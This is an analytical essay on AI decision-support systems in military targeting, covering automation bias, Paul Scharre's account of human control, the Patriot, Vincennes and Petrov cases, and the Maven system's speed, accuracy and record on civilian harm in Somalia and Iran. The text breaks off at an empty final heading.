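Excessive distrust can lead to worse decisions if the machine does the job better. In a US Air Force test called DASH 3, planners and AI systems each drew up courses of action. The US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. A commander who always preferred his staff's plans would have chosen from a much weaker set. However, the figures do not show whether a staff would have spotted the 3% of that system's plans that were unsound.

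### What an individual test leaves out

In most of these experiments, people decide alone and in safety, with no superior waiting for the answer. Staff in a wartime headquarters have orders, colleagues and quotas, and many are short of sleep.

Orders can make people without automation bias behave as if they had it. In the Gaza units that reportedly accepted a Lavender listing as confirmation, an analyst may have privately distrusted the software and followed his unit's practice anyway. Kahn and colleagues write that if a procedure requires personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior decision-makers, not the operator. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to automated settings for the 2003 accidents in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people.

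Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust a machine because they have watched others use it, and that military leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. A lieutenant who doubts a target may have to tell a colonel who has already briefed superiors on it. People may also defer to a system partly because sharing the decision will make them feel less guilt if things go wrong, which Dobos and colleagues describe as "moral buffering".

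Fatigue and fear could make people more or less likely to follow machine advice. A tired analyst may accept whatever is on the screen because questioning it takes energy, while a frightened crew may see an attack that their instruments do not show. The ten-second limit in the aircraft task adds some pressure, but far less than a night of incoming fire would. Lushenko lists lost sleep and anxiety among the conditions his survey could not reproduce.

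Commanders sometimes do not know that they are relying on a machine. A former senior Israeli military official said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from analysts or AI systems, according to the NZ Herald. Training in the strengths and weaknesses of AI would not help a commander decide how much to trust a report if he did not know that software had produced it.

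Short experiments also miss slow changes. An officer who has judged targets without machine advice for ten years may spot an error that someone trained entirely on machine recommendations would not. Dobos and colleagues discuss the fear that people who hand over moral decisions will gradually lose the ability to make them. Neither their experiment nor a twelve-minute survey could test that.

### Training or organisation

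The cadets' results make Kahn and colleagues cautiously hopeful that education can reduce some of the biases people show in a crisis, which political scientists often treat as nearly fixed. If so, armies could manage much of the problem by teaching officers how AI fails and giving them practice in checking it. The cadets' lower error rate and their attention to how well a source had been tested support this view. But the West Point study did not test it directly, which would mean training one group of officers and comparing them with a similar untrained group.

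The rival view is that the organisation matters more than the individual's psychology. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that decision-support systems succeed or fail in war mainly for organisational reasons, and that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias does. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that a human override late in the process is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. On this view, an army that only trains the final approver is misdirecting its effort.

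The organisational view fits the evidence from Israel better. In the experiment, Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts, yet some officers in Gaza described approving Lavender's names within seconds. These findings need not conflict, since they come from different people. But the officers in Gaza also worked under wartime orders and pressure for new targets, which could make even a wary person approve quickly. The experiment did not reproduce those conditions.

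Training still matters, because analysts who do not know what a confidence score means can make poor decisions even with an hour for each target. But the experiments measure what individuals do when they are free to disagree with the machine, so they cannot show how much of that freedom people keep in a working headquarters. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams. Researchers could give equally trained staffs the same recommendations, including some deliberate errors, impose a daily target quota on half of the staffs, and count how many errors each staff failed to catch.

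## Scharre on human control and how far it applies to machine advice

An army has to know what it wants people to contribute before it can train or organise officers to work with software. Paul Scharre has given an influential answer. He served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has written mainly about autonomous weapons, but several of his cases are about people who acted, or refused to act, on a machine's assessment of events, so they are also relevant to decision support.

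### In, on and out of the loop

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) sorts machines by when a person can intervene. A semi-autonomous machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval, so the human is "in the loop". A supervised machine continues unless someone stops it, so the human is "on the loop". With a fully autonomous machine, the human is "out of the loop" and cannot correct it in time. A thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is away, because she can't find out whether it did what she wanted until she returns.

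Scharre uses these categories to estimate how bad an accident could get. He defines damage potential as the harm a failing machine could do before a person corrects it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot may hit one wrong target before its crew notices, while one that nobody can reach may keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. He compares the person in the loop to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading before one failure sets off others.

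### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

The 2016 report has a chapter called "Centaur Warfighting", a title Scharre also gave to a law-journal article that year. The chapter distinguishes three roles that people play when they use weapons. The essential operator does work that the weapon needs to be accurate and effective. The moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for example whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. The fail-safe steps in if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

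One officer played all three roles during the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Two American F-15E jets were sent after a mobile radar in Serbia, and one launched a guided weapon at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre. The jet's weapons officer steered the weapon using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later clearly showed a church, and no one could identify a radar in it.

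The word "centaur" comes from chess, where Garry Kasparov, after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, started a form of the game in which people and computers play as a team. Scharre wants similar teams in war. Machines would take over much of the operator's work because they are often more precise, and people would remain as moral agents and fail-safes. He concedes in a footnote that when a chess player has only 30 to 60 seconds, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors, and he expected that limit to lengthen as computers improved. But chess requires no moral judgement, so an officer who no longer improves a plan may still be needed to decide whether anyone should carry it out.

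### What the cases show

In 2004 Scharre was in a sniper team watching a suspected Taliban route on the Afghan border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six walked a long loop around the team with two goats and a radio, reporting their position, and fighters soon followed. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre notes that the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants and concludes that shooting her would have been legal because she was taking part in the fighting. When the team later discussed what to do differently next time, nobody suggested shooting her. Scharre argues that a machine programmed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked her. Engineers could program an exception for children, but only if someone thought of it beforehand.

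Scharre's best-known case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that five American nuclear missiles had been launched. Petrov knew the system was new, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. He still thought the odds of a real attack were even, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

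The warning system was decision support, since it had no weapon attached. Petrov used knowledge that nobody had built into the system. His case can't show how often people get such judgements right, and if the attack had been real, his report would have deprived Soviet leaders of minutes they badly needed.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries destroyed two friendly jets. On 24 March, a battery's software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The Tornado was not transmitting the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and the battery lacked the codes to read it anyway. The battery needed human approval to fire, and a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training had seconds to decide. She approved the shot, which killed both airmen.

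The Army then kept its batteries on standby, so that none could fire until someone switched it to "operate". On 2 April another crew's screen showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, probably caused by interference between radars. Their commander ordered the launchers to "operate", but the battery was still set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles. It launched two interceptors, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

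Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", and Scharre agrees that the crews should have questioned the machine. But that criticism fits his account of the first shootdown less well. The lieutenant had no report of friendly aircraft nearby and no signal that contradicted the software's label, and the investigation cleared her. Questioning the software would have helped only if she had had some evidence that it was wrong. Tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

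Scharre contrasts the Patriot crews with those of the Navy's Aegis system, which connects a warship's radars to its weapons. Patriot crews in 2003 had a handful of modes, with rules that designers had written years earlier. Officers on an Aegis ship write their own rules for when the system may fire, starting months before deployment, and the captain approves them. Once the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules with the weapons disabled. Only the captain, or someone he has authorized in writing, can activate them. When Scharre watched a simulation of the most automated mode, the crew kept the firing key on red until they wanted to fire and turned it back immediately afterwards.

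Aegis was also involved in a disaster in July 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats when the airliner and an Iranian F-14 fighter took off close together from the same airport. The airliner was transmitting its identification signal and flying its usual route, but the crew became convinced that it was the fighter, and the captain ordered them to fire. Scharre thinks more automation might have helped, because Aegis should not have fired on that aircraft if its rules were well written.

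Petrov and the Vincennes crew both relied on their own idea of what the enemy was doing when they rejected a reading, but only the reading Petrov rejected was false. Petrov checked with people who had separate equipment, which should have shown the missiles if they were real. The Vincennes crew checked by sending radio warnings and got no reply, but the silence could have come from a hostile fighter or from airline pilots who had not realised the warnings were for them.

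The Navy changed its procedures after the Vincennes shootdown, and Scharre reported in 2018 that nearly thirty years had passed without a similar incident. But he warned that this record comes mostly from peacetime. John Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army's review of the Patriot shootdowns, told him that few military organisations would make the same effort. The Army judges Patriot commanders partly by how many trained crews they keep ready, so a more demanding course could count against them. Aegis crews, by contrast, use their system every day and see how it behaves.

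### What counts as meaningful control

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for what it thought every use of a weapon should have. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, feared that without a definition the phrase would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". As an example of what it excludes, they described a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A human fires the weapon in this case, but without meaningful control.

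They propose three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers build and test the weapon, and the military trains its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre deliberately set a modest standard. Another campaign group wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked a perfect view of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a rock could never be recalled once thrown. They count a fighter pilot firing at an enemy beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the pilot depends entirely on sensors and computers.

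The pilot example helps defenders of decision support because it suggests that a decision can be a person's own even when every fact comes from a machine. But the pilot has trained with his sensors, knows their limits, and mostly needs them to show where an aircraft is and whose it is. An officer approving a strike on a suspected militant may depend on a model's estimate of the suspect's role in an organisation, when nobody has explained to the officer how the estimate was made.

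Horowitz and Scharre also allow people to rely on colleagues, because each colleague is responsible for their own part of the decision. If software did that part, there may be no colleague responsible for it, which is the source of worries about a responsibility gap.

### The three roles when a machine only advises

An officer who uses a decision-support system may no longer be an essential operator in Scharre's sense. If software finds the target, ranks it and chooses the weapon more accurately than the staff would, the officer adds only his authority. Scharre does not object to automating the operator's work when machines do it better, and the US Air Force's DASH 3 test suggests that they sometimes do.

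People learn about a case by working on it. The weapons officer over Serbia was watching the camera because he had to steer. Scharre acknowledges in another footnote that the pressures that lead militaries to automate the operator's work could also make it harder for a person to act as moral agent or fail-safe. An analyst who has built a target file by hand knows where the evidence is thin, but an officer who receives a finished file has to find that out some other way, and his headquarters has to give him time to do it.

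A moral agent must know the morally relevant facts and be free to refuse. Scharre's team on the mountain could see that the spotter was a child, which made shooting her unthinkable to them. Suppose instead that software had picked up her radio, matched its signals to the fighters' movements, and listed an enemy spotter at those coordinates with high confidence. The entry would be accurate, and an officer could approve an attack without learning that she was five or six. On Scharre's reading of the law, the officer might even meet the 2015 standard without knowing her age, because he would have made a conscious decision with enough information to judge the attack lawful.

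A partial remedy, based on the Aegis example, is to exercise moral judgement before any target appears. A commander could require every file to include a recent image and an estimate of the person's age, and could set the alert threshold himself. But rules written in advance cover only what their writers foresaw, so someone still has to look at each case.

A person acting as a fail-safe needs a way to notice that the machine is wrong. Petrov could call the radar operators. The officer over Serbia could see the steeple, so twelve seconds were enough for him to notice the mistake. An officer checking one of Lavender's names for twenty seconds had no such clue, and an hour would not have helped much without evidence to examine.

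The Maven Smart System may make this harder, because an officer who sees only its combined picture of the battlefield may not know that the sources conflict. If a Soviet program had merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, Petrov might never have learned that the radars had detected nothing.

The Vincennes incident suggests that officers need a fail-safe too. If a commander is convinced that a building is an enemy headquarters, software could show him the clinic on its ground floor and require him to acknowledge it before he approves the strike.

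### Where the loop vocabulary fails

Every decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition, so the label covers both an officer who approves a name every twenty seconds and a board that spends a day on one building. The human can refuse a recommendation but may not know when to. Scharre saw this danger, and wrote that crews who trusted automation as the Patriot crews did would leave "a human in the loop in name only".

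The terms are more useful when we apply them to one step at a time. When a recommendation has become a default, the analyst is on the loop for that step. If the software's supplier set the alert threshold and nobody at headquarters can see or change it, everyone there, including the officer who approves each strike, is out of the loop on that choice. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes agency in such arrangements as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, which fits a headquarters better than a single label.

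Damage potential is the more useful idea for decision support. Suppose officers approve 100 targets a day, ten of them are wrong for the same reason, and nothing in the files shows the error (these figures are invented). If an audit finds the fault after three weeks, the officers will have approved 210 wrong targets. They reviewed each target separately and could have rejected it, but they never acted as a circuit breaker because no single case looked like a failure.

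The Patriot crews' first mistake was discovered within hours, when the Tornado did not return. But a man wrongly listed as a militant and killed may remain recorded as a militant indefinitely, because nobody has to establish afterwards who he was. This lack of feedback also limits the comparison with Aegis, whose crews learn from seeing their system work. For a target-generating system, checking a random sample of names each week would probably limit the damage more than adding another approval to every strike.

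### Finer distinctions and sharper criticism

In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that most policy proposals rely on meaningful human control or "appropriate human judgment", although people can exercise control in many ways. She proposes sorting human involvement by its purpose, type and target (what the person is supposed to oversee). According to PRIO (2025), the Norwegian research institute where she works, this should help militaries decide where to place people and what information to give them.

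Human control over a program that lists suspected militants can serve different purposes. An analyst should check individual names against separate evidence to catch mistaken identities. A commander should set the threshold, because it determines how much risk to impose on civilians. Somebody should also audit samples of the output to find out whether the model still works. A final signature on each strike is a poor way to do any of these jobs. The taxonomy makes such gaps in human control easier to find, but an army with too few analysts still has to decide which job matters most.

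The Modern War Institute article that questions late human overrides also disputes the belief that higher stakes make a human in the loop more necessary. It argues that oversight works better when stakes are low, because people can see errors, revisit decisions and tolerate delays. This is a good reason to doubt the human as a fail-safe, but a weaker reason to doubt the human as a moral agent. An officer who is bad at spotting a sensor fault under pressure may still be the right person to decide whether a target is worth the lives of the people next door.

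Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think Scharre is wrong about who will direct whom in the future partnership between humans and AI. They expect AI to direct teams of humans, as a minotaur's bull head directs its human body. This could happen without anyone giving a machine command authority. If an officer must justify himself in writing whenever he departs from the software's plan, but never when he follows it, the plan starts to work like an order.

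*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) takes a calmer view, describing AI as the latest step in a long process, including artillery and strategic bombing, that has moved those who use force further from those who suffer it. The distance has grown, but it does not always stop people from seeing what they are about to hit. The crew over Serbia, for example, saw the church even though their weapon was designed to keep them far from the target.

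### Scharre's later views on AI in targeting

In recent interviews, Scharre has divided the work between humans and machines by separating questions of fact from judgements that depend on context. With enough good images, software could probably learn to tell better than people whether a man in an alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Whether he is an enemy combatant depends on context, since civilians in some areas carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, while a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Scharre told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that humans would probably have to make such judgements for some time. He drew the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded after the Biden administration had ended.

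As the Israeli officers described it, Lavender gave a numerical answer to a question that Scharre thinks people should decide. Scharre was cautious about Gaza in the Carnegie Council interview, stressing that Israel denied the reports. His main point was that wartime urgency can override earlier restraints. After the First World War there was much anguish about unrestricted submarine warfare, yet the United States declared it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Limits that armies place on AI in peacetime may not last either.

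Military use of AI has advanced faster than Scharre expected. He told 80,000 Hours that over perhaps 15 to 20 years, militaries would make more use of AI to generate courses of action and to synthesise intelligence before it reached commanders. Maven already drafts courses of action, and AI-generated intelligence has reportedly reached senior Israeli leaders without being labelled as such. His worries that such intelligence may be biased or manipulated by an enemy therefore apply now.

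People on one's own side can also corrupt the information a system relies on. Scharre described VRYAN, a Soviet system from the 1980s that was meant to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents supplied bogus reports. An officer could have studied the system's output for days and still been misled.

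Scharre opposes using AI to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack, partly because nobody can test such estimates against real attacks. He would prefer a system trained to generate arguments that an alarm is false, which would give officers specific things to check, such as whether someone has left a training tape in the computer. A targeting staff could adapt the idea by using software to generate the strongest case that a suspected militant is a civilian. This would give the approving officer a specific reason to doubt the label on the screen, which the Patriot lieutenant lacked. But if the software produced equally forceful objections to every name, officers would soon learn to ignore them.

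## What faster targeting does to review and to civilian harm

The checks in Scharre's cases all took time. Petrov had to telephone the radar operators, and Aegis officers begin writing their rules months before a deployment. Armies buy decision-support systems largely to save time, but they also expect the software to spare civilians by identifying targets more precisely. Officers can clearly produce targets faster than they used to, but it is much harder to establish whether they also make fewer mistakes.

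### How much faster targeting has become

The best-known measure of speed comes from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series called Scarlet Dragon, which starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war with the help of more than 2,000 staff. This comparison measures efficiency and doesn't show whether the two groups were equally accurate. The exercises also can't measure civilian harm, because no civilians live near the practice targets.

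Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting every target that someone chooses or dismisses. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, later said Maven could already work at that rate, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars is a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes.

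US forces used faster targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran, striking about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Vision of Humanity, citing US Central Command, instead gives 13,000 as the number of targets, each of which may take several strikes. Either way, the average was about 340 a day.

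It is less clear how much of this pace came from Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which suggests an earlier rate of several hundred a day, not the 100 implied by a tenfold increase. Airwars notes that Israel, which has its own targeting software, reported hitting 1,600 targets in Lebanon in 24 hours in September 2024, after which the number dropped to 280. The supply of aircraft, missiles and targets already on file also limits how much a force can hit in a day.

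### Minutes per target

Suppose that ten teams (an invented number) review targets around the clock. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that, according to Project Maven, the programme can now support 5,000 targets a day, which would leave the same teams less than three minutes per target.

| Targets a day | Time per target with ten teams |
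|---|---|
| 340 (campaign average) | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 (first day) | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 (rate claimed for Maven) | 2.9 minutes |

These figures leave no time for breaks, handovers or a second opinion. In 14 minutes, a team could read a short file and look at a recent image, but could not request new surveillance and wait for the result. A headquarters would need 84 teams to spend two hours on each of 1,000 targets in a day.

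But the first day of a war may be a poor guide to review time. US forces hit the targets within 24 hours, but many of those targets had probably been on file for years, and reviewing them may have taken months. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) explains that planners turn a database of targets into a war plan, which operations staff break down into orders for the next two days. Maven produces targets before and during a war. Israeli intelligence had monitored hacked traffic cameras in Tehran for years before the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder.

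If 800 of the 1,000 targets had a full review before the war, the ten teams could spend five minutes confirming that nothing had changed at each one and 52 minutes on each of the 200 new targets. Fifty-two minutes is much less alarming, but it depends on those five-minute checks. An early review saves time on the day only if someone keeps the file current. A careful file from ten years ago may describe a building that has since changed hands, as the preliminary findings on the Minab school, reported by Klare, suggest.

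### Does the saved time go to judgement?

Supporters of Maven argue that its speed gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because it gathers the data and leaves the analysis to people.

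Faster data gathering gives a team more time to analyse each target only if the number of targets doesn't rise too much. Suppose a team has 100 working hours and ten targets. On Cukor's figures, it spends 9.7 hours gathering data for each target and 18 minutes analysing it. If software cuts the gathering time by 90% and the team still handles ten targets, it can analyse each for about nine hours. If it handles 79, it has the same 18 minutes for each as before. If its commander wants a tenfold increase, to 100 targets, analysis falls to less than two minutes each.

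So the argument holds only if commanders add fewer targets than the time saved by the software would allow. They often have an incentive to add more. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Some Israeli intelligence staff in Gaza had to meet daily quotas, which would have used up any time the software saved.

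Some of the 97% was also useful, because analysts who gather evidence themselves learn where it is thin. If software assembles the file, it has to show the gaps clearly, or analysts will have to use some of the saved time looking for them.

### What a slower tempo can protect

Stewart and Hinds (2023), a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, make the opposite case in *Algorithms of war*. They argue that a slower tempo lets forces see more, understand more and develop more options. They think the claim that faster software creates time for patience oversimplifies targeting, because extra time is useful throughout the process, including in the early steps that the software shortens. Staff who have not worked through a plan may also understand the situation less well.

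Their main example is a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of the city. The head of Central Command said his forces had lacked "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life", meaning a record of who is usually in a place and when they come and go. Software cannot speed up this observation, because an analyst who wants to know who sleeps in a house has to wait until night. Older footage of Kabul would have helped little, since the Taliban takeover had changed how people moved around the city.

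More time also lets commanders warn residents, wait for a unit with a smaller weapon, or decide not to attack. It lets civilians find shelter, stock up on food, or leave.

Delay protects civilians only if someone uses it to look again and the enemy can't do worse harm in the meantime. Both conditions often hold for a munitions depot that will still be there tomorrow, but they may not for a missile crew that could fire within the hour. While a commander waits, software can watch several approaches to a building at once and alert analysts when people arrive. The advisers' argument is therefore compatible with fast software, provided that the headquarters doesn't treat the first available answer as a reason to strike.

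### When the enemy sets the pace

Waiting sometimes leads to deaths on one's own side, because a mobile launcher may fire and drive away before a careful review is finished. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude sped up the campaign and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If software helps a crew find a launcher ten minutes sooner, it may save the people the missile was aimed at, including civilians.

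This argument justifies a shorter review only if the target is about to fire or escape and the review is what is delaying the strike. It works well for launchers during a war but badly for fixed targets on the first day, because the United States and Israel chose when to attack and could have finished checking beforehand. Hitting many targets at once, before the enemy can disperse, gives a military advantage, but it depends on aircraft and missiles arriving together and doesn't require a rushed review.

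A fast opening does not necessarily make a war short either. Nearly nine months after the campaign began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking oil tankers and American forces in the region. The early strikes may still have prevented many launches. But a headquarters that treats every barracks and office as urgently as a launcher gives up review time for little protection.

Speed also increases the harm a repeated error can do. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that mistakes spread faster when forces make targeting decisions faster, which raises what Scharre calls damage potential.

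### The case for fewer mistakes

The military's case for precision begins with the weaknesses of the older process. Probasco describes manual targeting as full of inefficiencies and possible errors, from collecting data to matching munitions to targets. According to CSIS, analysts sometimes worked from paper printouts from terminals in different places, and Cameron Stanley recalls people moving detections by hand between the separate systems that Maven replaced. Someone could copy a coordinate wrongly at each transfer. Letting analysts compare radar with video on a single map removes some of those opportunities for error.

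Software can also examine footage that nobody would otherwise watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, which may show a fighter and also children going into the house next door. Stewart and Hinds accept that faster and wider analysis could help people reduce the risk to civilians, and they mention proposals for tools that would alert forces to the presence of civilians or recognise the emblems on hospitals and ambulances.

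In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Analysts review Maven's labels and can discard bad ones, so these results do not mean that 40% of strikes would have hit the wrong thing. The figures also don't show how analysts working alone compare with analysts using Maven, which is the choice a commander actually has. A program that is often wrong can still help if it points analysts to footage they would have missed and they have time to check what it found.

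Accuracy also depends on where a force uses the software. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys reduced Maven's performance in Ukraine, and that its accuracy could fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq. Probasco found that soldiers in one exercise noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and its developers improved it.

CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, which is likely given how fast image recognition and language models have advanced. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon has no independent system for measuring the gap between Maven and human analysts. They write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

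Even if software makes strikes more precise, total civilian harm might not fall. If it cut civilian deaths per strike by 30% but the force carried out twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 40%.

### The Barisha strike

The 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha shows how a correct detection can contribute to a disaster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study that The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes the raid, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

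Most American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home after a day at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

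Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was inside, and a more accurate detector would not have either. What else the commander knew is not public, and he had soldiers on the ground to protect. If the vehicle had carried armed men, the detection might have saved some of those soldiers. But if the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the program exposed them to a danger they would otherwise have escaped, because nobody had noticed them.

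### Maven in Somalia

Shabibi's wider evidence comes from Somalia, where the United States has fought al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, for well over a decade. According to Manson, Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, and its first models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of the country. Shabibi compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after, using strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

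| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths coincides with the increase in strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 extra deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which bears more directly on precision but is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a difference this size between such small groups could be due to chance.

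Other changes in the same period could explain both the increase in strikes and the increase in civilian deaths per strike. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Forces there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would harm no civilians, and the administration loosened those rules. It also allowed lower-ranking officers to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules would likely have increased both strikes and civilian deaths per strike even without Maven.

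The software may have added to the effect. One would expect more strikes from a program built to find more targets faster, and Colin Carroll, who oversaw Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. But the comparison covers all strikes, whether or not Maven contributed to them, so it cannot separate the software's effect from that of the new rules. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, though the same figures cannot rule out that the toll would have been even higher without Maven.

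Casualty counts depend on who is counting and what they include. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed allegations that attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167. The low end of that range is below the minimum of 104 deaths over four years in Shabibi's study, probably because Airwars' range covers only declared or likely US actions, while the study includes all alleged ones.

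Researchers will find it harder to repeat the study for recent years. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US forces carried out at least 104 air strikes there in the first eleven months of 2026, but that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

### Fewer people working on civilian harm

The United States has also cut the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths, which could increase those deaths whatever software a headquarters uses. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, with deeper planning before attacks and real-time maps of where civilians were. It also opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff included experienced targeting specialists. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that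 the Trump administration dismantled the programme in 2025. The administration also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year.

Offices responsible for testing new systems also lost staff. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office lost staff just as it began to build clearer testing procedures.

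These cuts came too late to affect the Somalia figures, but they make the Iran campaign a poor test of Maven. If civilian deaths per strike turn out to be high, the cause could be the software, the missing specialists, the looser authority or some combination. The causes can also multiply each other's effects. In the earlier example, a headquarters that lost five of its ten review teams would have 7.2 minutes per target instead of 14.4 with the same software.

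Annual totals cannot separate these causes. The Pentagon acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, excluding deaths from strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that more than 140 of them died in two attacks in Yemen. A total that depends so heavily on two decisions is weak evidence of how well a force identified its other targets.

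### The records that would settle the question

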